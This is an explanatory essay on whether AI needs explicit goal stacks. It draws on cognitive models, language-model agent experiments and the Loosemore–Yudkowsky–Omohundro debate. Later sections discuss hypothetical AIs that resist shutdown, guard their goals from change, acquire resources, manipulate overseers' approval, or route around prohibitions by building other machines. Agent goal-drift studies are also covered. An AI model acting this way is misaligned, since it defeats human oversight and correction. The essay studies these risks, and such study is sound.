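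Suppose a woman spends two seconds memorizing the goal "he has tea". Ten seconds later, she spends two seconds on "the kettle is full". The newer goal then has an activation of 2.65 and the older one 1.68, so she goes to fill the kettle. Twenty seconds later the kettle is full, but the kettle goal is still more active, at 1.45 against 1.23. A stack would remove the finished goal and return to the older one, but in her memory something has to reactivate the older goal. The sight of an empty cup might do this, but only if she linked the cup to the goal before she put the goal aside.

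Altmann and Trafton compared their model with how long people took over each move of the puzzle. When people solved a four-disc problem without a mistake, the first move took 9.7 seconds on average and most of the others took two to three seconds. The ninth took 6.6 seconds and the thirteenth 5.4. In the model, people plan ahead and store several goals at these three moves, with fewer to store each time. The discs act as cues, since moving one usually uncovers the one to think about next.

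The model accounted for 99% of the variance in the times for four discs and 95% for five. When Altmann and Trafton stopped it from retrieving old goals, the figure for five discs fell to 52%. They then used the model, with all its settings unchanged, to predict mistakes.

| Problem | Fewest possible moves | Moves the model predicted | Moves people made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four discs | 15 | 17.7 | 19.2 |
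| Five discs | 31 | 50.6 | 53.5 |

A model by Anderson and Lebiere that used the stack matched the times equally well, but it solved every problem in the fewest possible moves. The two theories therefore differ in the errors they predict. The experimenters had advised people to deal with the larger discs first, which encouraged them to set explicit subgoals, so the results are weaker evidence of how people tackle a puzzle without such advice.

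Other experiments also found that retrieving a goal takes effort. In 2001 Anderson and Scott Douglass studied how people store and retrieve subgoals in 15-move problems, and identified retrieval as the most important source of difficulty. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving the Tower of London, a similar puzzle. People took longer to resume a goal when it had been suspended for longer or when the interruption was more complex.

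The version of ACT-R described in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) no longer has a goal stack. Its goal buffer holds a single item, and any other goal has to come from memory or from the surroundings. The experiments explain the change, because ACT-R is a theory of human cognition and a perfect stack made the model better than people at remembering goals. They gave no evidence that a stack made it worse at solving puzzles. Altmann and Trafton's approach is still in use. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) applies it to remembering to do something later.

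General intelligence doesn't require a reliable goal stack, since people manage without one. But people also seem to set explicit subgoals, so they are not purely diffuse systems. A stack keeps track of one's place in a task more reliably than human memory does. A machine with the last small step of a task on its stack would not forget it, whereas people forget such steps once the main goal is complete, which is why they leave their originals in the photocopier and their cards in the cash machine.

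### Goals too abstract to decompose

STRIPS can plan for "he has tea" because one of its operators has those words on its add list, but no operator adds "the robot has been helpful". A designer could write a rule that serving tea makes the robot helpful, but the rule would be wrong if the father were asleep, had just drunk four cups, or wanted to make his own. The designer could add an exception for each case, but new cases would keep turning up.

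Loosemore observes that many of the abstract terms in a logical AI will have no clear reference in the world. He asks whether a machine that reasons about "infelicity" could point to an instance and be sure it was right. If it can't recognise one reliably, it can't tell when a goal about infelicity is complete.

One can build a more general argument against stacks from this. Before a machine puts "make tea" on its stack as a way of being helpful, something has to judge that tea would help this person now, and that judgement may depend on almost any information the machine has. The stack only stores and orders the results of such judgements, so the machine's understanding must come from somewhere else.

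Designers can write down some of that understanding in advance. Hierarchical task networks contain a library of ways to break down tasks, with conditions for using each one. Bridge Baron, which used this method, won a world championship for bridge programs in 1997. But bridge has fixed rules and a clear score, whereas two people in the same house may disagree about what counts as help.

The argument from abstract goals shows that a stack is not sufficient for general intelligence, but not that a stack rules it out. Most computer programs, including those that simulate neural networks, keep a stack of unfinished procedures, and the stack doesn't determine how clever the procedures are. To prove that a machine with a stack can't be general, Loosemore would have to show that the stack stops the machine from using what it understands.

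A robot with a strict goal stack might understand that a sleeping man doesn't want tea, yet carry on because "he has drunk a cup of tea" is the newest goal and the robot doesn't use that understanding until the goal is achieved. The remedy is to let new information reopen a decision at any level, as Soar does. The stack then keeps track of the work, while the robot judges what helps using a separate system, possibly one of many weak constraints. Loosemore could fairly say that most of the intelligence in such a machine would be outside the stack.

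Diffuse motivation doesn't supply the missing understanding either, because a relaxation network also depends on what its designer or experience has put into its links.

This exposes a confound in the historical case against goal stacks. STRIPS and GPS had explicit goals, but they also had very little knowledge, nearly all of it written by hand. People control their behaviour differently, but they have also spent decades learning about the world. The old programs might have failed to become general because of their stacks, their lack of knowledge or both. The relaxation networks of 1986 had just as little knowledge, and the one that played noughts and crosses could do nothing else, yet Loosemore does not take this as evidence that relaxation is too brittle.

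Tyrrell and Bryson came closest to removing the confound, because they gave every design the same senses and skills. Edmund, which attended to one drive at a time, performed competitively in that comparison, but the simulated animal never had to work out what an abstract goal meant. A better test would take a machine with explicit goals, give it broad learned knowledge and set it vague tasks. Researchers can now run such a test because language models supply much of that knowledge.

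## Whether goal stacks are too brittle: evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents let researchers separate the effect of a goal list from the effect of knowledge, which nobody could do with STRIPS. A network trained on a vast amount of text does the thinking, and nobody has coded a goal into it. The scaffold around it often keeps an explicit task list and may start subagents, which are further runs of a model that each handle part of the task. If an agent does better with a list than without one, extra knowledge can't explain the improvement, because the network is the same.

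The network is diffuse in that billions of learned weights contribute to each word it produces. But it calculates each word in a fixed number of steps, whereas Loosemore's swarm relaxation machine would settle into a stable state. These agents are therefore a good test of explicit goals but only a loose test of Loosemore's alternative.

### One task inside an agent

Suppose the daughter asks a coding agent to fix her father's pill-reminder app, which has rung an hour late since the clocks changed. The agent's scaffold is invented, but it combines features of two real ones. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), a planner subagent explores the code and writes a plan, which the user reviews. The planner can't change files because the scaffold gives it only tools for reading. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the scaffold shows the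 model its current to-do list before every turn and tells it to keep exactly one task in progress.

| What the agent does | Stack-like part | Diffuse part |
|---|---|---|
| A planner subagent reads the code and proposes three tasks: reproduce the fault, correct the time conversion, run the tests | The main agent waits for the subagent to return | The network infers from "an hour late" which code to suspect |
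| The agent reproduces the fault with a simulated clock | One task is in progress and the others wait | The network chooses a date that will reveal the fault |
| It corrects the conversion and adds a task: check that tonight's reminder won't ring twice | The new task joins the list | The network connects a second reminder with a second dose |
| A test fails, and a subagent investigates and reports the cause | The main task stays suspended until the report arrives | The network judges which of many files matter |
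| It marks every task complete and stops | The empty list ends the work | The network judges that the repair is good enough |

STRIPS would have required a designer to list the risk of a double dose in advance. The network identifies that risk while working on something else, and the list ensures that the agent comes back to it.

The to-do list also controls the agent less than the goal stack controlled STRIPS, which always worked on its newest goal. The scaffold only shows the model the list, and the model can follow it, rewrite it or ignore it. Some newer systems enforce the order. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can call itself on a subtask, and only the answer returns to the parent call. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same arrangement as a stack of frames, where the running model sees only the top frame.

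### How long a task agents can finish

The first popular task-list agents, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, appeared in spring 2023. BabyAGI ran a loop in which a language model did the first task on a list, added new tasks and reordered the list. Both programs often repeated steps without making progress. The models of 2023 also made many mistakes on short tasks that needed no list, so these failures are not proof that goal lists are brittle.

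Agents have improved a great deal since then. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent has an even chance of completing. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

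The exact values are uncertain. GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes on the original tasks, but 214 minutes when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements.

A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do any job that takes a person 16 hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR likens the people it times to new hires, who take longer than someone who knows the project. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring included the work's overall quality. The horizons are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle goals as abstract as "look after my father".

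Language-model agents count against the idea that explicit goals make a machine fail as soon as something unexpected happens. METR's longest tasks resemble debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. An agent can't get a long horizon by cutting a job into independent pieces, because METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to agents being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

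But METR's figures don't show whether goal lists helped. METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model, from ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, to commercial coding agents such as Claude Code. Each time horizon therefore measures the model and its scaffold together.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an agent must work out the goal as well as how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%, obtained with different harnesses (scaffolds). The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

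The headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own product,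 but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of a goal stack. The richer harness preserved plans, but it also preserved observations, guesses about the rules and memories of failed attempts, any of which could have raised the score. To test a goal stack, researchers would have to give the model the same memory in both conditions and add a list of goals in only one.

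Astra's behaviour is still informative, because it wrote explicit plans without a scaffold that required them. One of its notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to coloured mechanisms in a game. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote search programs and planners for particular games. Astra supplied the goals and knowledge that designers once had to write by hand, then used explicit plans much as the old programs did. However, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize does not claim that solving them amounts to general intelligence.

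### The same model with and without a plan

In ReAct, the model's thoughts, actions and observations form one growing record, and the scaffold keeps no separate list of subtasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReCAP*, compared ReAct with a scaffold that maintains a tree of subtasks. The model writes a complete list of subtasks and attempts the first. If that subtask is too big for a single action, the model breaks it down. When a subtask ends, the scaffold shows the model the parent task's remaining subtasks again, and the model revises them. The scaffold keeps only the path from the whole task to the current subtask, so ReCAP is a goal stack whose entries the model can rewrite.

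| Tasks | Model | Number of runs | Success with ReAct | Success with ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cooking, every action immediate | GPT-4o | 100 | 38% | 70% |
| Simulated cooking with waiting times | GPT-4o | 100 | 24% | 53% |
| Short household tasks in text | GPT-4o | 134 | 84% | 91% |
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | GPT-4o | 200 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| Repairing faults in software | GPT-4.1 | 500 | 39.6% | 44.8% |

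The goal stack helped most in the kitchen, where a recipe could need as many as 82 actions, and not at all in the short fact-checking task. When a lettuce already occupied the chopping board, the ReAct agent often kept stacking an onion on it and taking the onion off again. The ReCAP agent, which had the goal stack, went back to its plan and moved the lettuce. It coped better with the surprise, contrary to what the brittleness argument predicts.

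ReCAP and ReAct differed in more than the stack, though. ReCAP repeats the rules every ten calls and gives the model hints after an invalid action, while the ReAct agent on the kitchen tasks used the benchmark's original prompt. The ReAct score on the software tasks came from a public leaderboard and a somewhat different program. ReCAP also cost about three times as much on the household tasks.

Decomposition alone can't explain the gain. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested ADaPT, which splits tasks but gives each subtask a separate context. It scored 40% and 14% on the two kinds of cooking, no better overall than ReAct. Showing the model the parent task's plan again probably accounts for much of the difference. Depth also mattered. On one cheeseburger recipe, success fell from 80% to 10% when they limited the tree to three levels, and to zero when they limited it to two.

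Separate contexts worked better in *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which isolated subtasks so that a mistake in one would not affect the others. Its agents beat strong alternatives on travel planning, simulated science experiments and questions that require several sources, and used up to 82% less text. A subtask seems to need enough of the parent's plan to serve its purpose and little else, but how much is enough depends on the task.

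*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested nested model calls on very long inputs. The model writes code that divides the input and passes the pieces to further model calls, which can make calls of their own. At depth 0, it can write code but can't call another model. The table gives the scores for GPT-5, whose calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Maximum depth | Questions about a code base | Research across 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
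|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Deeper calls helped a lot when the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries, and hardly at all when the answer was in a few documents. The counting test had only 50 questions and the pairs test 20, so small differences mean little. A weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, got worse at the code questions as depth increased, from 66% at depth 0 to 44% at depth 3. It often made mistakes in the code it wrote, and each added level gave it more chances to make them.

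Models can also divide a task badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% with recursive calls, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26% to 5.6%. When Zhang, Kraska and Khattab added hints about how to break the problems down, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32%. In these experiments the model divided up information more than motives, so the results support using nested subtasks but don't show much about what an agent should want.

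Planning helps less without feedback. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) tested agents that write fast programs for graphics chips. Adding an explicit planner consistently made the results worse unless the agents also had feedback from earlier attempts, in which case the planner improved them, especially for models that were weak at reasoning.

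Experiments with robots show similar results. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra controlled a robot in 42 tasks. Adding a planning subagent raised its average score from 22.8 to 26.0, but its score on the longest tasks fell from 23.1 to 21.5. A subagent that gave feedback raised the average to 30.0. Shakey's designers learned that a robot should check the world after every action, and this still applies to a far more capable model.

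### Errors that breed errors

An agent can have a perfect plan and still fail to carry it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the best open model tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

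If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A small gain in reliability can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks, whatever scaffold it uses.

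Real models did worse than the formula suggests, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more they inserted, the more new mistakes the model made, and larger models had the same problem. A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, including its own errors. This is a weakness of diffuse control, because everything in the context can influence the next step, whether it should or not. STRIPS was brittle in other ways, but a wrong answer at one step did not impair its ability to compute the next.

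Models trained to reason before answering largely escaped this effect. Large models that had to answer at once could add up no more than six numbers in a single turn. GPT-5, which could write out its reasoning first, managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Rumelhart and colleagues made a similar point about people who do long multiplication on paper.

Removing old answers from the record also helped the models that didn't reason first. This may be one reason why subagents work, since each starts without its parent's accumulated mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an extreme case in which models completed a million-step task using decomposition, error checks and voting. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues chose the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one mistake in a thousand moves would almost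 certainly fail. If it made five independent attempts at each move and took the majority answer, its chance of finishing without a mistake would be about 99%. The puzzle suits this method unusually well, because its strategy is known and the correct next move depends only on the current position and the previous move.

In ordinary work, agents must also make the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models, using a language model to classify the failures. As tasks grew longer, errors in planning and memory became the most common type of failure. Sinha and colleagues had excluded planning errors by supplying the plan, so the two results are compatible.

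### Returning to the original goal

Wang predicted that a subgoal could outlive its purpose, and researchers can look for this in language-model agents. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The agent then came under pressure to pursue profit from news stories and emails, none of which told it to change its goal. The drift score is the fall in the share of money invested in line with the goal, compared with a run without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score would be 0.2.

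All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

Another experiment imitated a subgoal on a stack. The agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a set size, then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, and only occasionally kept shares it should have sold. In general, the agents were more likely to leave old investments in place than to make bad new ones.

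Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. When they replaced the agents' past replies with nonsense, drift grew as the nonsense accumulated, although most of the statistical tests here were inconclusive.

Newer models resisted this kind of pressure when Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, with 10 runs for each model. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o mini still drifted noticeably over 30 rounds. But when another model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already moved away from its goal, it often continued in the same direction. Some models identified the correct goal but still failed to sell the old shares. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

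In both studies, the goal was explicit text at the start of the record, and the model determined how much weight it got at each step. The experiments show that a written goal can lose influence when control is diffuse. A scaffold with a real stack could have checked the size of the fund, removed the profit goal and shown the agent its original goal again. Neither study tested whether this would have prevented the drift. It might not have been enough for the models that had already identified the right goal and didn't act on it.

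### Two readings of the evidence

One reading is that explicit goals work well when something else, here the network, interprets them. ReCAP's results support this. On three of the cooking tasks, it raised success from 10% to 33% with the small model Qwen2.5-32B and from 63% to 90% with GPT-4o, so the stronger model gained at least as much. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) also found that agents that chose one step at a time made early mistakes and rarely recovered, whereas agents that explicitly looked ahead often did. Looking ahead differs from keeping a goal stack, but it also adds structure that the network did not supply on its own.

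Alternatively, the stack may be a convenience whose function better models will take over. The planner for graphics-chip programs helped weak reasoners most, and a planning subagent did not improve Astra's performance on long robot tasks. Astra also scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 once its harness preserved its reasoning, without a task list from the programmers.

A model that absorbs the goal stack still has explicit goals if it lists subgoals in its notes or private reasoning. Evidence for purely diffuse control would be a model that did equally well on long tasks without writing a plan anywhere. The models that had to add numbers without written steps fell far short of this in 2025. Even if the list does become unnecessary, that is a much weaker criticism than Loosemore's claim that it is too brittle.

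Researchers could separate the two readings by measuring how much an external list adds to successive generations of models. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) defines the contribution of one part of a scaffold as

Δ = (score with the part) − (score without it).

A fair test would give both versions the same model, memory, feedback and amount of computation. The tasks would also have to get harder as the models improve, because a list can't add much to an agent that already succeeds nearly every time. If Δ stayed large on tasks near the limit of each new model's ability, the external list would be doing something the network does not. If Δ shrank to zero even on those tasks, the models would have learned to do the list's job internally.

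Researchers could use the investment fund for a second test, in which a strong model takes over from one that has drifted, with and without a scaffold that restores the original goal before each decision. If only the agents with the scaffold recovered, that would be good evidence for keeping the goal outside the network. If the strongest models recovered equally well without it, the scaffold would be convenient but unnecessary for recovery too.

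## Whether a goal-stack machine would follow its goal to absurd ends

The agents that ran the simulated investment fund failed by drifting away from their goal, but writers on AI risk worry more about a machine that always sticks to its goal. In one widely discussed example, engineers tell a very powerful machine to make people happy, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip because drugs raise its measure of happiness more than a better life would.

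Choosing a different goal doesn't obviously help. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a hypothetical machine powerful enough to put any moral theory into effect everywhere. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone, because the dead don't suffer, and if told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

Yudkowsky's version, which Loosemore quotes, starts with a neural network that has learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces. An AI that pursues whatever this network classifies as happiness might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiles. The network never saw such pictures in training, so it may not have learned to reject them. Bill Hibbard, whose proposal Yudkowsky was criticising, objected that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny drawing from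 a human face. Loosemore thought this reasonable and developed a longer argument that such a machine would be incoherent.

### Why almost any goal leads to the same subgoals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a goal as modest as playing chess could make a machine dangerous. A chess robot can't play once it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. It also has a reason to protect its goal from being changed. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and would try hard to avoid being given the goal of burning them.

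*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later essay on the same robot, adds that the robot would want money for chess books and tutors, and more computers to run its programs on. The essay also predicts that such systems will spread copies of themselves over a wide area, so that losing one copy matters less.

The robot derives these subgoals from its goal and its knowledge of the world, much as STRIPS derived a walk to the kitchen from "he has tea", so nobody has to program them in. Omohundro applies the argument to any design, including neural networks and theorem provers, provided that the system is powerful enough and picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal.

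*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some subgoals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The paper's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including counting grains of sand. Together, the theses imply that a highly intelligent machine could care about nothing that people care about and still compete with them for resources.

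How far this applies to a goal stack depends on how long the goal lasts. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the tea robot's goal is "a cup of tea stands within his reach", it has a reason to stay switched on for the ten minutes the job takes, and none afterwards. It also needs only enough battery power for that job. The original STRIPS could plan to hide its off switch only if a designer had listed "hide the switch" as an operator. A general AI would learn new operators, so it wouldn't have this limitation.

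Omohundro (2008) also limited the prediction to machines whose designers take no special precautions. The dispute with Loosemore is largely about whether an intelligent machine would take some of those precautions itself.

### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine reasons from its goal, "make people happy", to the plan of putting everyone on a drip.
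2. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts may not match the world, its probabilities may be mistaken, and it has to cut its searches short because its resources are limited.
3. Its makers tell it that the plan results from a design error, and a great deal of its other knowledge supports them.
4. An intelligent machine with so much evidence against a conclusion would doubt the conclusion and reconsider.
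5. The machine in the story goes ahead anyway. It must therefore treat its conclusions as beyond error, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.
6. Such a machine knows that it is fallible but has to act as if it were infallible. It is therefore incoherent, and could not function as a superintelligence.

In the longer version of his paper, Loosemore also argues that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence throughout its "childhood". A machine that kept doing this would have learned too little about the world to outwit anybody.

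He also predicts that engineers who tried to build one would ask it to help with its own redesign long before it had access to any drugs. It would point out the contradiction and recommend changing to swarm relaxation, in which all of the system's work consists of consistency checks. It would do this to become more stable, whether or not it shared human values. The redesigned machine would then defer to its makers' intentions on every plan.

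This prediction is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If the contradiction stops the machine from becoming intelligent, the machine may never be able to diagnose the fault, and if it is intelligent enough to redesign itself, the contradiction hasn't crippled it. Loosemore could say that the machine reaches a level of intelligence at which it can diagnose the fault but is not yet dangerous. But he would still have to explain why it would change its goal as well as its methods of reasoning. Bostrom argues that a machine that improves itself has a reason to keep its final goal, because a version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one.

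### The genie knows, but doesn't care

A machine's code determines how it judges plans. If the code contains no instruction to look for the programmers' intentions and act on them, discovering those intentions won't change what the machine does. Yudkowsky thought that people who argue like Hibbard instead imagine a ghost in the machine, a sensible being that reads the code, sees what the programmers meant and corrects their mistake.

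In 2013, Rob Bensinger, who later worked with Yudkowsky, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He summed up his answer as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers wanted, perhaps better than they did, but would act on that understanding only if its goal referred to what they wanted.

Bensinger also pointed out that the makers write the first version of the code long before the machine is intelligent enough to help. They could tell this version to adopt better values once it understands them, but they would have to define "better values" in terms it could already use. To get those terms right, they would have to solve the problem themselves, and a mistake would lead the machine to develop the wrong values.

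### Errors about facts and errors about goals

The tea robot can make either kind of error. Suppose it is about to spoon the contents of a tin into the cup when the daughter says, "That's plant food." Later, as it reaches for her father's shoulder, she says, "I didn't want you to wake him." The robot believes her both times, but how it responds depends on its goal.

| The robot's goal | "That's plant food" | "I didn't want you to wake him" |
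|---|---|---|
| He has drunk a cup of tea | It looks for the tea, because its plan would fail | It wakes him |
| He is contented | It looks for the tea, because plant food would make him ill | It stops if it expects waking him to upset him |
| His daughter's request is fulfilled as she meant it | It looks for the tea | It stops |

In the top row, the robot is willing to admit that it is fallible, and it corrects its belief about the tin at once. It also accepts that the daughter wanted something else, but this doesn't affect whether her father has drunk a cup of tea, so the robot has no contradiction to resolve. Its belief that it might be wrong applies only to what it believes, and a goal is neither true nor false.

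Step 4 of Loosemore's argument fails here. Evidence can overturn the conclusion "A drip will make people happy" if the machine's goal uses the ordinary concept of happiness. But if the machine's makers defined happiness as a level of dopamine, the conclusion is correct by that definition. Their protests are then evidence that they chose a bad definition, which the machine may also recognize, but not evidence that the conclusion is false.

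Critics made this objection in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's paper, and one suggested "goal infallibility" as a better name for what he was attacking. Loosemore replied that his doctrine describes a machine that sticks to the literal wording of its goal despite massive evidence that its plan is inconsistent with that goal. He also reported that when he met Omohundro at the symposium, Omohundro readily accepted that the doctrine was implicit in the systems Omohundro had in mind.

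Loosemore also called the line between final goals and subgoals "pretty artificial". Everyone agrees that a machine should revise a subgoal when evidence shows it is misguided. He would treat final goals the same way, removing their special status and relying on many other constraints to prevent drift. This design is coherent, and a machine built this way might well reject the drip. It shows that designers can avoid fixed final goals, but it doesn't show that a machine with a fixed final goal contradicts itself.

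Loosemore must therefore assume that the machine treats its written goal as a fallible account of something else, such as what its makers wanted. Yudkowsky and Bensinger must assume that the goal binds the machine regardless of what it understands about why people wrote it, and that a machine with a badly wrong goal could become very capable.

The argument from childhood is an objection to that last premise, but it applies only to faults that show up early. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize the hours a person spends smiling.

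| What the machine can do | Hours of smiling a day | Does the person want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make tea | 1 | Yes |
| Keep the person company | 3 | Yes |
| Give a drug | 16 | No |

Until the machine can get the drug, it keeps people company and makes tea, and its makers see nothing wrong. It learns about the world as well as a machine with a better goal would. The fault in its goal stays hidden until the machine has more options, whereas a fault in its reasoning would have caused trouble from the start.

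Language-model agents come closer to Loosemore's premise than the machines he was criticising. Their users write goals in ordinary words, and the network that interprets those words also holds the agent's knowledge of what people usually mean. Such an agent can readily recognise that nobody who asks for happiness wants a dopamine drip, but it may still not act on that knowledge. In the investment-fund experiments, some models identified the correct goal but left the wrong shares in place, though they weren't pursuing a rival goal with any determination.

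### Checking plans with the makers

Loosemore's preferred safeguard is checking code, a part of the program that compares each plan with what the makers say they intended. He complains that the disaster stories assume the makers did their best, yet leave out an obvious precaution. Yudkowsky agreed that checking code was an extremely good idea but warned that, for a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction, rewiring their brains might be easier than improving its code.

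Loosemore asked why the machine would rewire anybody before checking whether they approved. He thought Yudkowsky had tacitly ranked efficiency above every other directive, and that a designer could easily rank it near the bottom.

Loosemore and Yudkowsky describe different safeguards. Loosemore's is a rule that blocks every plan until the makers approve it, including a plan to rewire their brains. Yudkowsky's is a score that rises with the makers' approval, and a machine can raise it by changing either its plans or the people who judge them. The Regret Button in Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has the same flaw as this score. The button belongs to an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user describes and avoids any future in which the user presses the button. In the essay, a burning beam falls on the user as he reaches for the button, which stops him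 from pressing it but doesn't remove his reason for wanting to.

A blocking rule is better, but it has gaps. The robot might ask, "May I give your father something to cheer him up?" and the daughter might say yes because she thinks it means biscuits. The rule must cover what the robot tells her and treat persuasion as an action that needs approval. Omohundro also warned that a machine will treat any barrier between itself and its goal as a problem to solve. For example, if its makers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden work. The code that checks the machine's actions is safest when the planner can't count getting around it as progress.

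A goal stack makes this safeguard easier to add. STRIPS finishes its plan before the robot moves, so a person can check the list of steps first. Some coding agents already have users review a plan before work begins. But a reviewer can judge only the consequences she foresees, so she might approve a plan to boil the kettle without thinking of the noise.

### Goals that end

Designers could also give a machine only goals it can finish. Once it finished the task, it would no longer have a reason to guard its battery or its off switch.

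The usual objection is that a robot can never be certain it has finished. The maximizer that kept adding flasks, for example, scores each plan by the probability that the father has tea when he wakes. Even at 99%, it could go back to the living room and replace the cup if he has knocked it over, and further precautions might raise the probability again.

| Precaution | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in expected score |
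|---|---|---|---|
| Go back and replace the cup if necessary | 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 |
| Leave a spare cup | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Stand guard over both cups | 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 |

Each precaution gains a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. If precautions carry no penalty, the robot keeps taking them, and a goal that looked finite becomes endless. If each one carries a penalty of 0.002, the robot goes back once and then stops, because the penalty for the spare cup is larger than the gain. At 99%, all the remaining precautions together can add no more than 0.01, so even a modest penalty stops the robot. But the penalty must cover the right things. If it covers electricity but not annoyance, the robot may take precautions that use very little electricity but annoy the father a great deal.

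A simpler approach is to program the robot to remove the goal once its estimated probability of success reaches a threshold of 99%. The extra 0.9% then has no value, and the robot stops without weighing the downsides of continuing. This answers the objection if the threshold is part of the mechanism that removes goals. If a maximizer above the stack controls that removal instead, it will keep the goal because carrying on scores slightly higher.

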